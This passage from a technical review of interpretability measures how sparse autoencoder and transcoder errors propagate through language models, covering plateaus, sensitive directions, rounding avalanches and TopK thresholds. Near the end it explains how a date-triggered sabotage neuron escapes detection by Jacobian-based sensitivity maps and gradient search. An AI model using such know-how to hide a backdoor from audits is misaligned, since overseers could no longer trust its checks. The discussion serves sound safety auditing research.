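The result depends on what counts as a random direction. Gurnee drew directions uniformly, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A uniformly random error lies mostly along directions in which activations vary little, so later layers are unlikely to respond much to it. A reconstruction error is the difference between an activation and an attempted copy of it, so it is more likely to lie along directions the model uses.

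Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two baselines that take this into account. In the first, the error pointed along the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. In the second, it pointed along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. They gave both errors the same length as the autoencoder's.

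They left the activation under test out of these differences. An earlier baseline moved each activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original activation. They found that this subtraction changes the output more than other errors of the same length, so comparing against that baseline would have made the autoencoder look better than it is.

Most of the excess disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, the errors of autoencoders with different numbers of active features produced nearly the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine why.

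Their reply changes the explanation for the damage, but the reconstructions still have the KL divergence that Gurnee measured. It shows that other errors with a realistic direction do about as much damage, so the autoencoder has no special defect that needs explaining, at least on average. Real reconstruction errors in GPT-2 still do more damage than uniformly random ones, and an estimate based on uniformly random errors would be 2.2 to 4.5 times too low. The experiments don't establish how close any real error comes to the worst case.

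Both experiments also compare averages on one small model. Gurnee compared reconstructions with 500 random errors on individual tokens and found that some were about as bad as a typical random error, while others were far worse. Rare tokens were no more likely than common ones to show a large gap between the two. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens in some contexts are hard for autoencoders throughout the model. This matters for replacement models because the theoretical argument that errors partly cancel assumes that errors at different layers are independent.

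Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Their reconstruction errors are long but produce a low KL divergence, because training moves the errors into directions to which the later layers are less sensitive. When the researchers lengthened an error without changing its direction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. A harmless error can therefore become harmful when lengthened in the same direction, and a condition number at the original activation would not reveal this.

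### Which part of the error a linear map can predict

If an autoencoder's error comes only from model features it lacks, the error should be the sum of those features. Each feature has its own direction, so a linear function of the activation could estimate how active the feature is. A linear map from the activation to the error should then predict the error well.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear maps to 150,000 of them, and measured the accuracy of the predictions on the rest. They made two predictions for each autoencoder:

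- The squared length of the error. The linear map accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance.
- The error vector itself. The map accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance, with lower figures for autoencoders that had more features or used more of them at once.

Shrinkage explains only part of the second result. If the map had learned only that reconstructions are too short, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would be close to 1, but it was about 0.5.

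The researchers call the part of the error vector that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied, larger autoencoders with the same number of active features had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error, across several orders of magnitude in autoencoder size. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as the autoencoders grew.

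Several further tests suggest that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer features that a larger autoencoder could learn. Engels and colleagues took an autoencoder whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Choosing the original autoencoder's active features with a slower, more accurate method reduced its unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly affected the nonlinear error.

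The researchers added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction, one at a time, and ran the rest of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. The model's predictions therefore depend on the nonlinear error about as much as on the linear error, which larger autoencoders can capture, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

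If the trend continues, a larger autoencoder with the same number of active features will eventually stop getting much more accurate and will still miss some of what the model uses. A claim that the model lacks a mechanism could then be wrong because the mechanism is in the part the autoencoder misses. Engels and colleagues also found that large autoencoders mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones, so a larger autoencoder can lower the average error and still be least accurate in the same contexts.

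### Replacing every MLP at once

The experiments above replace the activation at one layer. A replacement model makes approximations throughout the network, so errors can build up as the layer-sum formula describes.

The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained were fairly accurate by the usual measure. The largest for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Like most published figures, these were measured on the original model's activations, not on the altered activations each layer receives inside the replacement model.

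When transcoders replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The researchers made the test hard by using only prompts where the original model gave the correct token a probability below 80%, so a replacement model would match more often on easier text. Larger transcoders matched more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than those trained separately for each layer.

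This is still the standard figure. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, gives a match rate of about 50% for this kind of full replacement.

Match rates can be far higher on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested replacement models of four Qwen3 models on 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks it studied. The replacement for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This doesn't show that transcoders have become almost exact, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ from those in the 50% result.

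The choice of prompts alone can change the match rate a lot. If a model gives one token a probability of 99%, that token's logit leads every other by at least 4.6, and an error that changes each logit by up to 2.3 cannot change which token ranks first. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 40% and 30%, the lead is 0.29, and changes of 0.15 in opposite directions are enough to reverse their order. Refusals that depend on a close decision are more like the second case. A match rate is therefore informative about a safety claim only if the prompts resemble those the claim covers.

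Other kinds of replacement model show the same accumulation of error. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) approximates all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 Small with products of sparse matrices. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries, without adding new ones, reduced the loss to 3.44. Fine-tuning can lower the loss by adjusting later matrices to compensate for errors in earlier ones, so a lower loss does not show that each matrix better approximates the one it replaced.

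*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer performed close to normal at image recognition when transcoders replaced only its later MLPs. Performance fell when transcoders replaced the MLPs at every layer for all parts of the image. This may be because reconstructions are less accurate in early layers and their errors pass through more layers, the same two causes that the Llama-3-8B certificates in the previous section suggested.

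A transcoder can also make inherited errors worse by responding to them differently from the MLP it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 at one layer, with similar results at the others. A transcoder that closely matches the MLP's output on the original activation may therefore match it poorly when the activation shifts slightly.

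### What error nodes restore

Full replacement often changes the model's output, so Ameisen and colleagues study individual prompts with the local replacement model described earlier. Its fixed corrections make its output match the original model's exactly, but only on the one prompt it was built for.

An exact match on one input, after correction, is little evidence that an approximation will be accurate on others. Suppose part of a network computes x², and an approximation computes 4x. At x = 3 the right answer is 9 and the approximation gives 12, so we add a correction of −3. The corrected approximation, 4x − 3, is exact at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 13 instead of 16. A much worse approximation, −x, needs a correction of 12. The result, 12 − x, is also exact at x = 3, but it falls to 8 at x = 4.

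To test how far the agreement extends, the researchers changed features in the local replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over the following layers, the direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, while its size could become drastically wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, normalisation scales an activation back down when a change makes it longer, but the local replacement model keeps using the scaling factor from the unchanged prompt.

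This is a problem for any claim that goes beyond the prompt under study. Researchers also measure how much of the computation passes through the corrections, commonly with two scores calculated from a diagram in which the corrections appear as error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score covers whole paths from the prompt to the output, and is the share of influence that never passes through an error node.

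The replacement score is usually much lower, because a single error node disqualifies a whole path. If 90% of the influence at every step came from features, only 59% of the influence along a five-step path would come through features alone.

The newest cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token but lets the number in each layer vary. They compared it with three alternatives on the same 100 prompts.

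| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Same number of features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Total fixed per batch of tokens in training | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU, with a penalty on active features | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The best method leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained (FVU), and about 38% of the influence on the output passes through at least one error node. JumpReLU has the highest FVU but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. More features provide more paths that avoid error nodes, even if the reconstruction is less accurate. Neither score is a match rate, because researchers calculate both with the error nodes still in place.

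The average FVU also does not show the large differences between layers. With the same number of features in every layer, FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. The new method improved the middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded tokens with unusually long activation vectors from both training and evaluation, so the reported error does not cover these tokens. Almost all of them were the first token of a passage, so the exclusion may not matter much for ordinary text.

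Making a transcoder larger reduces its error slowly. In these experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 11%. If that rate continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

### Why loss recovered looks so high

The most common summary of these experiments is loss recovered, and its weak point is the zero baseline mentioned in the first section. In that section's Gemma 2 2B example, zeroing the activations raised the loss to 12.44. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens gives almost the same loss, so a score of zero corresponds to a model that has lost practically everything it learned.

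A very poor model can score well on such a scale. Suppose a predictor ignored the prompt and used only the overall frequency of each token, with a loss of 7.5. It would score 52% against the original model's loss of 2.94.

Researchers can also express the damage as pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the damaged model's. Bushnaq and colleagues report this measure for their decomposition of a small language model whose loss was 2.71 after full training. The third column below is a calculation for comparison that uses Gemma's zero baseline of 12.44.

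| Parts of the decomposition in use | Loss | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 98.7% | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 97.6% | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.8% | 8% |

Loss recovered falls by about three percentage points from the first row to the last, while compute recovered falls by a factor of ten. Loss recovered would be even higher with the true zero baseline for this model, since the KL divergence of about 67 reported earlier implies a loss far above 12.44.

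Compute recovered is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how the developers trained the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparing models this way requires assuming that their training used compute about equally well. Few papers report compute recovered, and the 10% for GPT-4 in the first section is one of the exceptions.

The training curve also suggests why the same increase in loss can be more serious in a stronger model. Late in training, a model needs a lot of compute to reduce its loss a little. On the curve of Bushnaq and colleagues, each 0.01 increase in loss between 2.94 and 3.02 is equivalent to losing about 5% of the remaining compute, compared with about 10% between 2.71 and 2.84.

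The same reasoning applies to KL divergence. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the average increase in loss equals the KL divergence from the original to the damaged model. The Gemma figures fit this closely, with a KL divergence of 0.10 and a loss increase of 0.11.

A less formal argument is that the same KL divergence may correspond to more lost structure in a strong model than in a weak one. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, and a strong model probably has many specialised mechanisms that each help with only a few of the harder ones. An approximation could discard a large share of those mechanisms and still predict most text well. A weak model has fewer mechanisms to spare, so the same loss of structure would produce a larger KL divergence. Nobody has measured how much structure a given KL divergence corresponds to in a frontier model, so the argument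 is a reason for caution but can't be used to calculate a correction.

A tool with a low figure for compute recovered can still be useful, because a researcher looking for the features behind one behaviour may not need the rest of the model to work. But neither compute recovered nor loss recovered shows which abilities the approximation has lost. Two reconstructions could have the same loss even though one has become worse at completing rare surnames and the other at recognising a disguised request for malware.

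### Whether benchmarks of autoencoders are reliable

Because reconstruction scores leave so much out, researchers also grade autoencoders on practical tasks, and SAEBench is the standard benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked SAEBench's quality metrics in three ways. The first check ran a metric repeatedly on the same autoencoder with different random seeds to measure how much of a score is noise. The second applied the metrics to synthetic autoencoders whose true quality is known. The third tested whether a metric could distinguish between autoencoders at different stages of training.

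Two metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. One is Spurious Correlation Removal, which tests whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. The other is Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether removing the features for one concept affects only the detection of that concept. Both involve edits similar to those a safety researcher might want to make with an autoencoder, such as removing a dangerous concept without disturbing anything else.

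The remaining metrics were noisier and worse at telling good autoencoders from bad ones than researchers had assumed. The most reliable was a version of sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of features predict whether a text involves some concept. Even this metric was poor at separating variants of the same type of autoencoder. A small improvement on SAEBench may therefore be noise, and a developer who relied on it to choose an autoencoder for a safety audit could easily pick the worse one.

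## Experiments that perturb activations to see which errors grow

A reconstruction produces one error for each activation, and researchers don't control its direction or length. To learn how other errors would affect the later layers, they can add errors of their own choosing. They run the model on a prompt, store the activation x at one layer and token, and add a vector of length s in a direction d. They then run the remaining layers on the altered activation and measure how much a later activation or the next-token probabilities change. Repeating this for many lengths and directions maps the model's sensitivity around x.

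When s is very small, dividing the change in the output by s approximates the factor by which the Jacobian stretches d. Larger values of s show how far from x that factor stays accurate. Many experiments keep the activation's length fixed and rotate it towards d, so they report the size of the perturbation in degrees. A rotation of 40° moves an activation by about 68% of its length. The Gemma 2 2B reconstructions from the first section have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the originals, which corresponds to an angle of about 23°.

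### Plateaus around real activations

Small changes to GPT-2 Small's activations can leave its output almost unchanged. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took ten-token passages of web text and rotated an early activation in random directions. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after rotation barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

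The damping therefore depends on the starting point, and sensitivity measured at real activations may underestimate sensitivity at activations that a researcher constructs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations by taking the SAE features active on a real prompt and swapping each for another feature of the same strength. In the most careful version, the new features also had similar angles to one another. The plateaus around these activations were still less pronounced than those around real ones, and the SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. A researcher who switches features on and off to test a mechanism may therefore be working where the model damps errors less than it does around real activations.

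Between two plateaus, the output changes abruptly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the activation after the first layer with a mixture of the activations A and B from two prompts, and measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F stands for the remaining layers and α runs from 0 to 1. Some pairs called for different continuations, such as one prompt ending in "the street was very" and another ending in "the street was in". For these, the distance stayed nearly flat, jumped, and went flat again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it grew almost in a straight line in the smallest model.

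Janiak and colleagues then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights produced almost straight lines. A sharper jump means greater sensitivity in a narrow zone. If 80% of the change happens along 10% of the path, the output changes eight times faster there than on average. A condition number computed on the plateau does not reflect this sensitivity.

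Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the pattern to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer slightly flattened the plateaus and steepened the border between them. When they fixed every MLP's output at its average along the path, the plateaus disappeared, whereas fixing the attention outputs had little effect. The norm of the MLPs' Jacobians also spiked at the border. A reconstruction error that is harmless at one activation can therefore change the prediction at another that lies closer to a border, and FVU does not measure how close an activation is to a border.

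### Directions that break the plateau sooner

How far an activation can move before leaving a plateau can depend on the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards the activation of another real prompt changed the output sooner than moving towards an artificial activation. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the steepest change came after an average distance of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards artificial ones. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the result with Mendel, because the problem with baselines that Lee and Heimersheim discovered may explain much of it.

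The superposition hypothesis gives a theoretical reason to expect errors in some directions to matter more. Under this hypothesis, feature directions overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference while still responding to features that are present. It should therefore react more strongly to an error along one feature's direction than to an equally long error spread over several.

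Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They perturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of 30 short web passages and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they found how far the activation had to move before the effect crossed a threshold, first along each direction alone and then along mixtures of the two. They fitted the results with

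(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

Here A and B are the distances needed to reach the threshold along each direction alone, and a and b are the components of a mixed perturbation that just reaches it.

If p is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture reaches the threshold at the same total distance as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture has to go further, so the model is more sensitive to either direction alone than to the mixture. The extra distance approaches 41% as p grows without limit. The last column of the table gives this distance for the median p, assuming equal sensitivity.

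| Kind of direction | How researchers obtain it | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE features | Decoder directions of the most active features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | Search for the direction that changes later activations most | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
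| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired passages | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | Uniform random choice | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The three kinds of candidate feature have exponents above 2, while the three controls stay close to 2. The random-difference control is the strictest because it differs from the contrastive directions only in using passages that share no concept. The contrastive result also held in five other models and across different layers, thresholds and output measures, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63.

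An exponent of 2.3 has a small effect with two directions, but the effect grows with the number of features. If the formula extends to 100 equally sensitive features, an error spread evenly over all of them could be about 35% longer than an error along a single feature before crossing the threshold. The true exponent may also be higher. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 along test directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them.

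Individual directions differ far more than this. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. A reconstruction that leaves out one important feature can therefore do more damage than one with a larger error spread over many directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Training might make models robust in general, or the later layers might move an activation back towards the region where real activations lie. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that did not behave like features.

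### Layers that damp errors and layers that amplify them

Some damping happens even when nobody perturbs the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not oppose each other like this, and GPT-2 and Phi lacked the pattern. Since GPT-2 does have plateaus, something else must produce them in that model.

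To check that the next layer was responding to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to double its normal strength. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly with that contribution. They then used the next layer's Jacobian to find which directions it opposed, averaging the Jacobian with its transpose to get a symmetric matrix. If an error lies along an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, its component in that direction is multiplied by 1 + λ.

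Among the directions that carried most of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered around −1, where the next layer removes the component completely, and 0.5, where it increases the component by 50%. The same layer therefore damps some errors and amplifies others. This calculation follows only the component along the original direction, so it misses any new error that a layer can write in other directions while removing the original one.

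Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, an SAE trained on one layer is partly reconstructing features that the model is about to remove. Errors in those features would do little harm, but they count in full towards the reconstruction error.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar recovery from steering vectors. After the researchers inject a vector, the perturbation's component along that vector decays exponentially over later layers, and the angle between the perturbed and unperturbed activations shrinks. Dilution may explain part of the smaller angle, because an error of fixed length makes a smaller angle as the residual stream's norm grows.

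Other measurements show growth, and the pattern differs between models. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimates the norm of each layer's residual Jacobian. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm falls from about 18 at the first layer to 0.75 at layer 20, but the last layer is strongly expansive again. In Pythia-410M, it averages between 1.05 and 1.53 in layers 6 to 12 and between 2.0 and 12.3 in the later layers. So an error at the same relative depth could shrink in one model and grow in the other.

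Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed small perturbations through a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The perturbations grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. Their size in the middle was almost exactly proportional to their starting size, so the linear approximation behind the condition number worked well for errors this small. Below a certain starting size, this was no longer true because rounding error dominated.

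### Rounding errors that vanish or avalanche

Computers store numbers with gaps between neighbouring values, so rounding erases a change much smaller than the gap. A change that survives alters the last digits of a few numbers. Later results are then rounded differently, and the difference can spread through the network. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, call this an avalanche. They perturbed the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B and found that a tiny change in the early layers either disappeared or grew rapidly.

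They distinguish three regimes. The sizes below are for Llama 3.1 8B in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Regime | Size of the perturbation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Below a threshold of about 10^−10 | The final activation stays identical to the last bit |
| Chaotic | Just above the threshold, shown at 10^−10 | Rounding errors grow by similar amounts in every direction |
| Signal-dominated | Much larger, shown at 0.1 | Growth depends on direction, broadly as the Jacobian predicts |

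The borders between regimes depend on the input and the number format. They occur at larger perturbations with 16-bit numbers and at much smaller ones with 64-bit numbers.

On the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian stretches the most sensitive direction by a factor of 615 and the least sensitive by almost nothing. But the largest perturbation that left the final activation unchanged was close to 10^−10 in both directions, and in nearly all of the other 4,094 directions the researchers tested. At this scale, whether the final activation changes depends on the gaps between the numbers the computer can store, and hardly at all on the Jacobian.

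The final activation never moved by more than about 0.015 in any of these tests, even though some amplification factors (the change in the output per unit of perturbation) were very large. As the perturbation increased in tiny steps, the median factor was zero, but the mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million, depending on the model and prompts. The large factors result from dividing by very small steps. For example, a jump of 0.0001 after a step of 10^−11 gives a factor of 10 million.

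Such small movements can still change the output when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed an input where the top two logits were nearly equal and perturbed it by up to 10^−8 on a fine grid. About 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different top tokens, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions. A guarantee that requires a margin between the top two logits, like the one in the section on forward error, would not cover this input.

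The avalanches come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, not from the function the network is meant to compute. A single measurement with a tiny perturbation gave an amplification factor of over 900 in a direction where the true value was about 615. Averaging over 100 slightly different inputs mostly cancelled the rounding errors and brought the estimate near 600. Anyone who estimates a condition number by perturbing an activation should therefore avoid very small perturbations or average over many.

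The Gemma reconstruction errors have a length of about 58, which should put them in the range where direction matters. The rounding experiments don't suggest that such errors grow uncontrollably, but they do mean that the same model can produce different outputs on two computers when tokens are nearly tied.

### How one changed token alters the rest of a text

So far, the output has been a single prediction. When a model writes text, it adds each chosen token to its input, so one changed token affects everything that follows. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying the same.

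KL divergence also accumulates as a text gets longer. The divergence between two models over whole texts is the sum of their average divergences at each token, where the averages are over texts the first model writes. The Gemma autoencoder had a divergence of 0.10 per token on ordinary text. If that figure also held for generated text, the total after 100 tokens would be 10. A text from the original model would then be, on geometric average, about 22,000 times less likely under the model with the autoencoder.

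Jaca and colleagues added small random vectors to a prompt's embeddings in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then let it write with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In about 90% of cases, the two runs being compared at first produced identical text, and the distance between their internal states sometimes even shrank. Once one token differed, the runs separated quickly. The added vectors had lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005, close to the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers in the model's usual range, so rounding may have contributed.

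Attention carries the perturbation forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short attention windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together because the perturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any token. With long windows, they diverged, but later than with very short ones.

Jaca and colleagues describe this behaviour as chaotic. In a textbook chaotic system, the distance between two nearby paths grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The model's runs separated in jumps, so exponential curves fitted them poorly and the researchers could not reliably estimate a single exponent. The number of tokens before the first difference is a more useful measure here, although two texts that differ in wording may still reach the same answer.

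An error can also affect later tokens without changing the next one. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disrupted different groups of directions in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Apart from the direction of the predicted token, disrupting the directions that varied most between prompts changed the output immediately, and often changed how the model approached the task. Disrupting the next most variable group changed the output only several tokens later. Errors in this second group could look harmless when measured by next-token KL divergence.

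Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, report a case where errors shrink. They compare a model continuing from its own earlier reasoning steps with the same model continuing from the correct steps. Their bound multiplies the norms of the Jacobians from one step to later steps, much as the layer-sum formula does for layers. They prove that this amplification decays for one-layer transformers trained on certain regression problems.

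In those problems, each reasoning step carries out one step of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error. Near the solution, each step brings two slightly different estimates closer together. If each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, about 11% of it remains after ten steps.

The result does not extend to the language models in the same paper. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to run graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest path. The bound grew exponentially over six steps, and the extra loss from the model's own mistakes could also grow exponentially. The bound was about 8 times the measured gap for Qwen-1.5B and 100,000 to a million times the gap for the other two models, so it is a poor estimate of the actual gap.

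The two studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Jaca and colleagues compare two runs of the same model, which can take different routes to the right answer or agree word for word on a wrong one. Li and colleagues measure distance from the correct steps. In their language-model calculations, they also represent each predicted token by the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings. This average changes smoothly, so it leaves out the abrupt token changes that caused most of the divergence in Jaca and colleagues' study.

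Li and colleagues also give an example in which comparing only the errors at individual steps would lead someone to choose the worse model. Training with coarsely rounded weights increased the error at each step but reduced its amplification by more, and the final loss fell. With 1-bit weights, amplification fell by a factor of 3.6 on one graph algorithm and 5.8 on another.

### What sampled directions and prompts miss

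A sensitivity map describes how strongly the network amplifies small errors near the activations that researchers tested. It can reveal sensitive directions but can't rule out others elsewhere. Averages over random directions are especially unreliable for ruling them out, because trained networks amplify very few directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. In the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each layer stretched its most sensitive direction about a million times as much as its least sensitive one. In the middle layers, the ratio was between 100 and 1,000. The product of the Jacobians of all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the amplification.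 In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank from 326 to about 42, concentrating the model's sensitivity in fewer directions.

The effective rank limits how much a random test can reveal. If σ is the largest stretching factor, r the effective rank and n the number of dimensions, then the typical (root-mean-square) stretching of a random error is at most

σ × √(r/n)

For Llama, this is about 0.04σ. The typical random error therefore understates the worst case by a factor of about 25 or more.

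Testing more random directions improves the test only slowly. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1.6% of its length along any particular direction, and even the best of 1,000 random vectors has about 5%. An SAE's own errors test it better, because they point in the directions that matter for it. But they don't show how the model would respond to the errors of a different SAE, or of the same one on unusual text.

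Sampled prompts have a similar limitation. If 1,000 random passages produce no highly sensitive activation, up to about 0.3% of similar passages could still produce one, by the 3/N rule from the section on certificates. The rule doesn't cover prompts that an attacker would write. Several of the plateau experiments also used prompts of only five or ten tokens, far shorter than most conversations with a deployed model.

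A map can miss the date-triggered neuron from the section on backward error. The neuron's input, t, stays below the threshold on every prompt without the date, so its derivative is zero there and a Jacobian computed on such a prompt shows no sign of the sabotage. A large enough perturbation in the right direction would activate the neuron. But if t depends on a single direction in 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation would typically need to be about 64 times as long as one in that direction to move t by the same amount, and a perturbation that long would probably disrupt much else in the model.

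Researchers can search for sensitive directions instead of sampling directions and testing each one. MELBO, for example, searches for directions that maximise the change in later activations. Searching is much more likely than sampling to find the few directions that matter, but a search that follows the gradient of the output can still miss the date trigger.

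## Thresholds where a small error changes an internal selection

The linear approximation behind a condition number fails where a model or tool keeps only the highest of a set of scores. A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps only the k features with the largest scores. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to the few sub-networks that score highest. Under greedy decoding, a language model outputs the token with the largest logit. An error may have almost no effect until it lifts a discarded score above a kept one, and then the result changes abruptly.

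Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps one feature (k = 1), and the top two scores are 2.01 and 2.00. The coefficients, which are the features' weights in the reconstruction, are (2.01, 0). If the second score rises to 2.02, they become (0, 2.02). The scores have moved by 0.02, but the coefficient vector has moved by

√(2.01² + 2.02²) ≈ 2.85

which is about 140 times as far.

Derivatives at the starting point don't reveal this. A tiny increase in the second score leaves its coefficient at zero, so the derivative and the predicted change are both zero. The condition number there is only about 1.4, yet the relative change grew about 200-fold. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across a region that contains a tie, because the jump stays about the same size however close the two scores are.

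A ReLU autoencoder doesn't have this problem because it drops a feature when the feature's score reaches zero, and by then the coefficient has also shrunk to zero.

### Correcting estimates that use derivatives

Activation patching tests a component directly by replacing its activation with the value from a different prompt and measuring how the output changes. This is slow because every component needs a separate run, so interpretability researchers rely on derivatives. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Each estimate is the gradient of M multiplied by δ, where M is the output measure, such as the log-probability of the correct token, and δ is the change in the activation.

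Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in this estimate:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. One more backward pass gives the first term, which researchers can add to the estimate. They can also divide the term's size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

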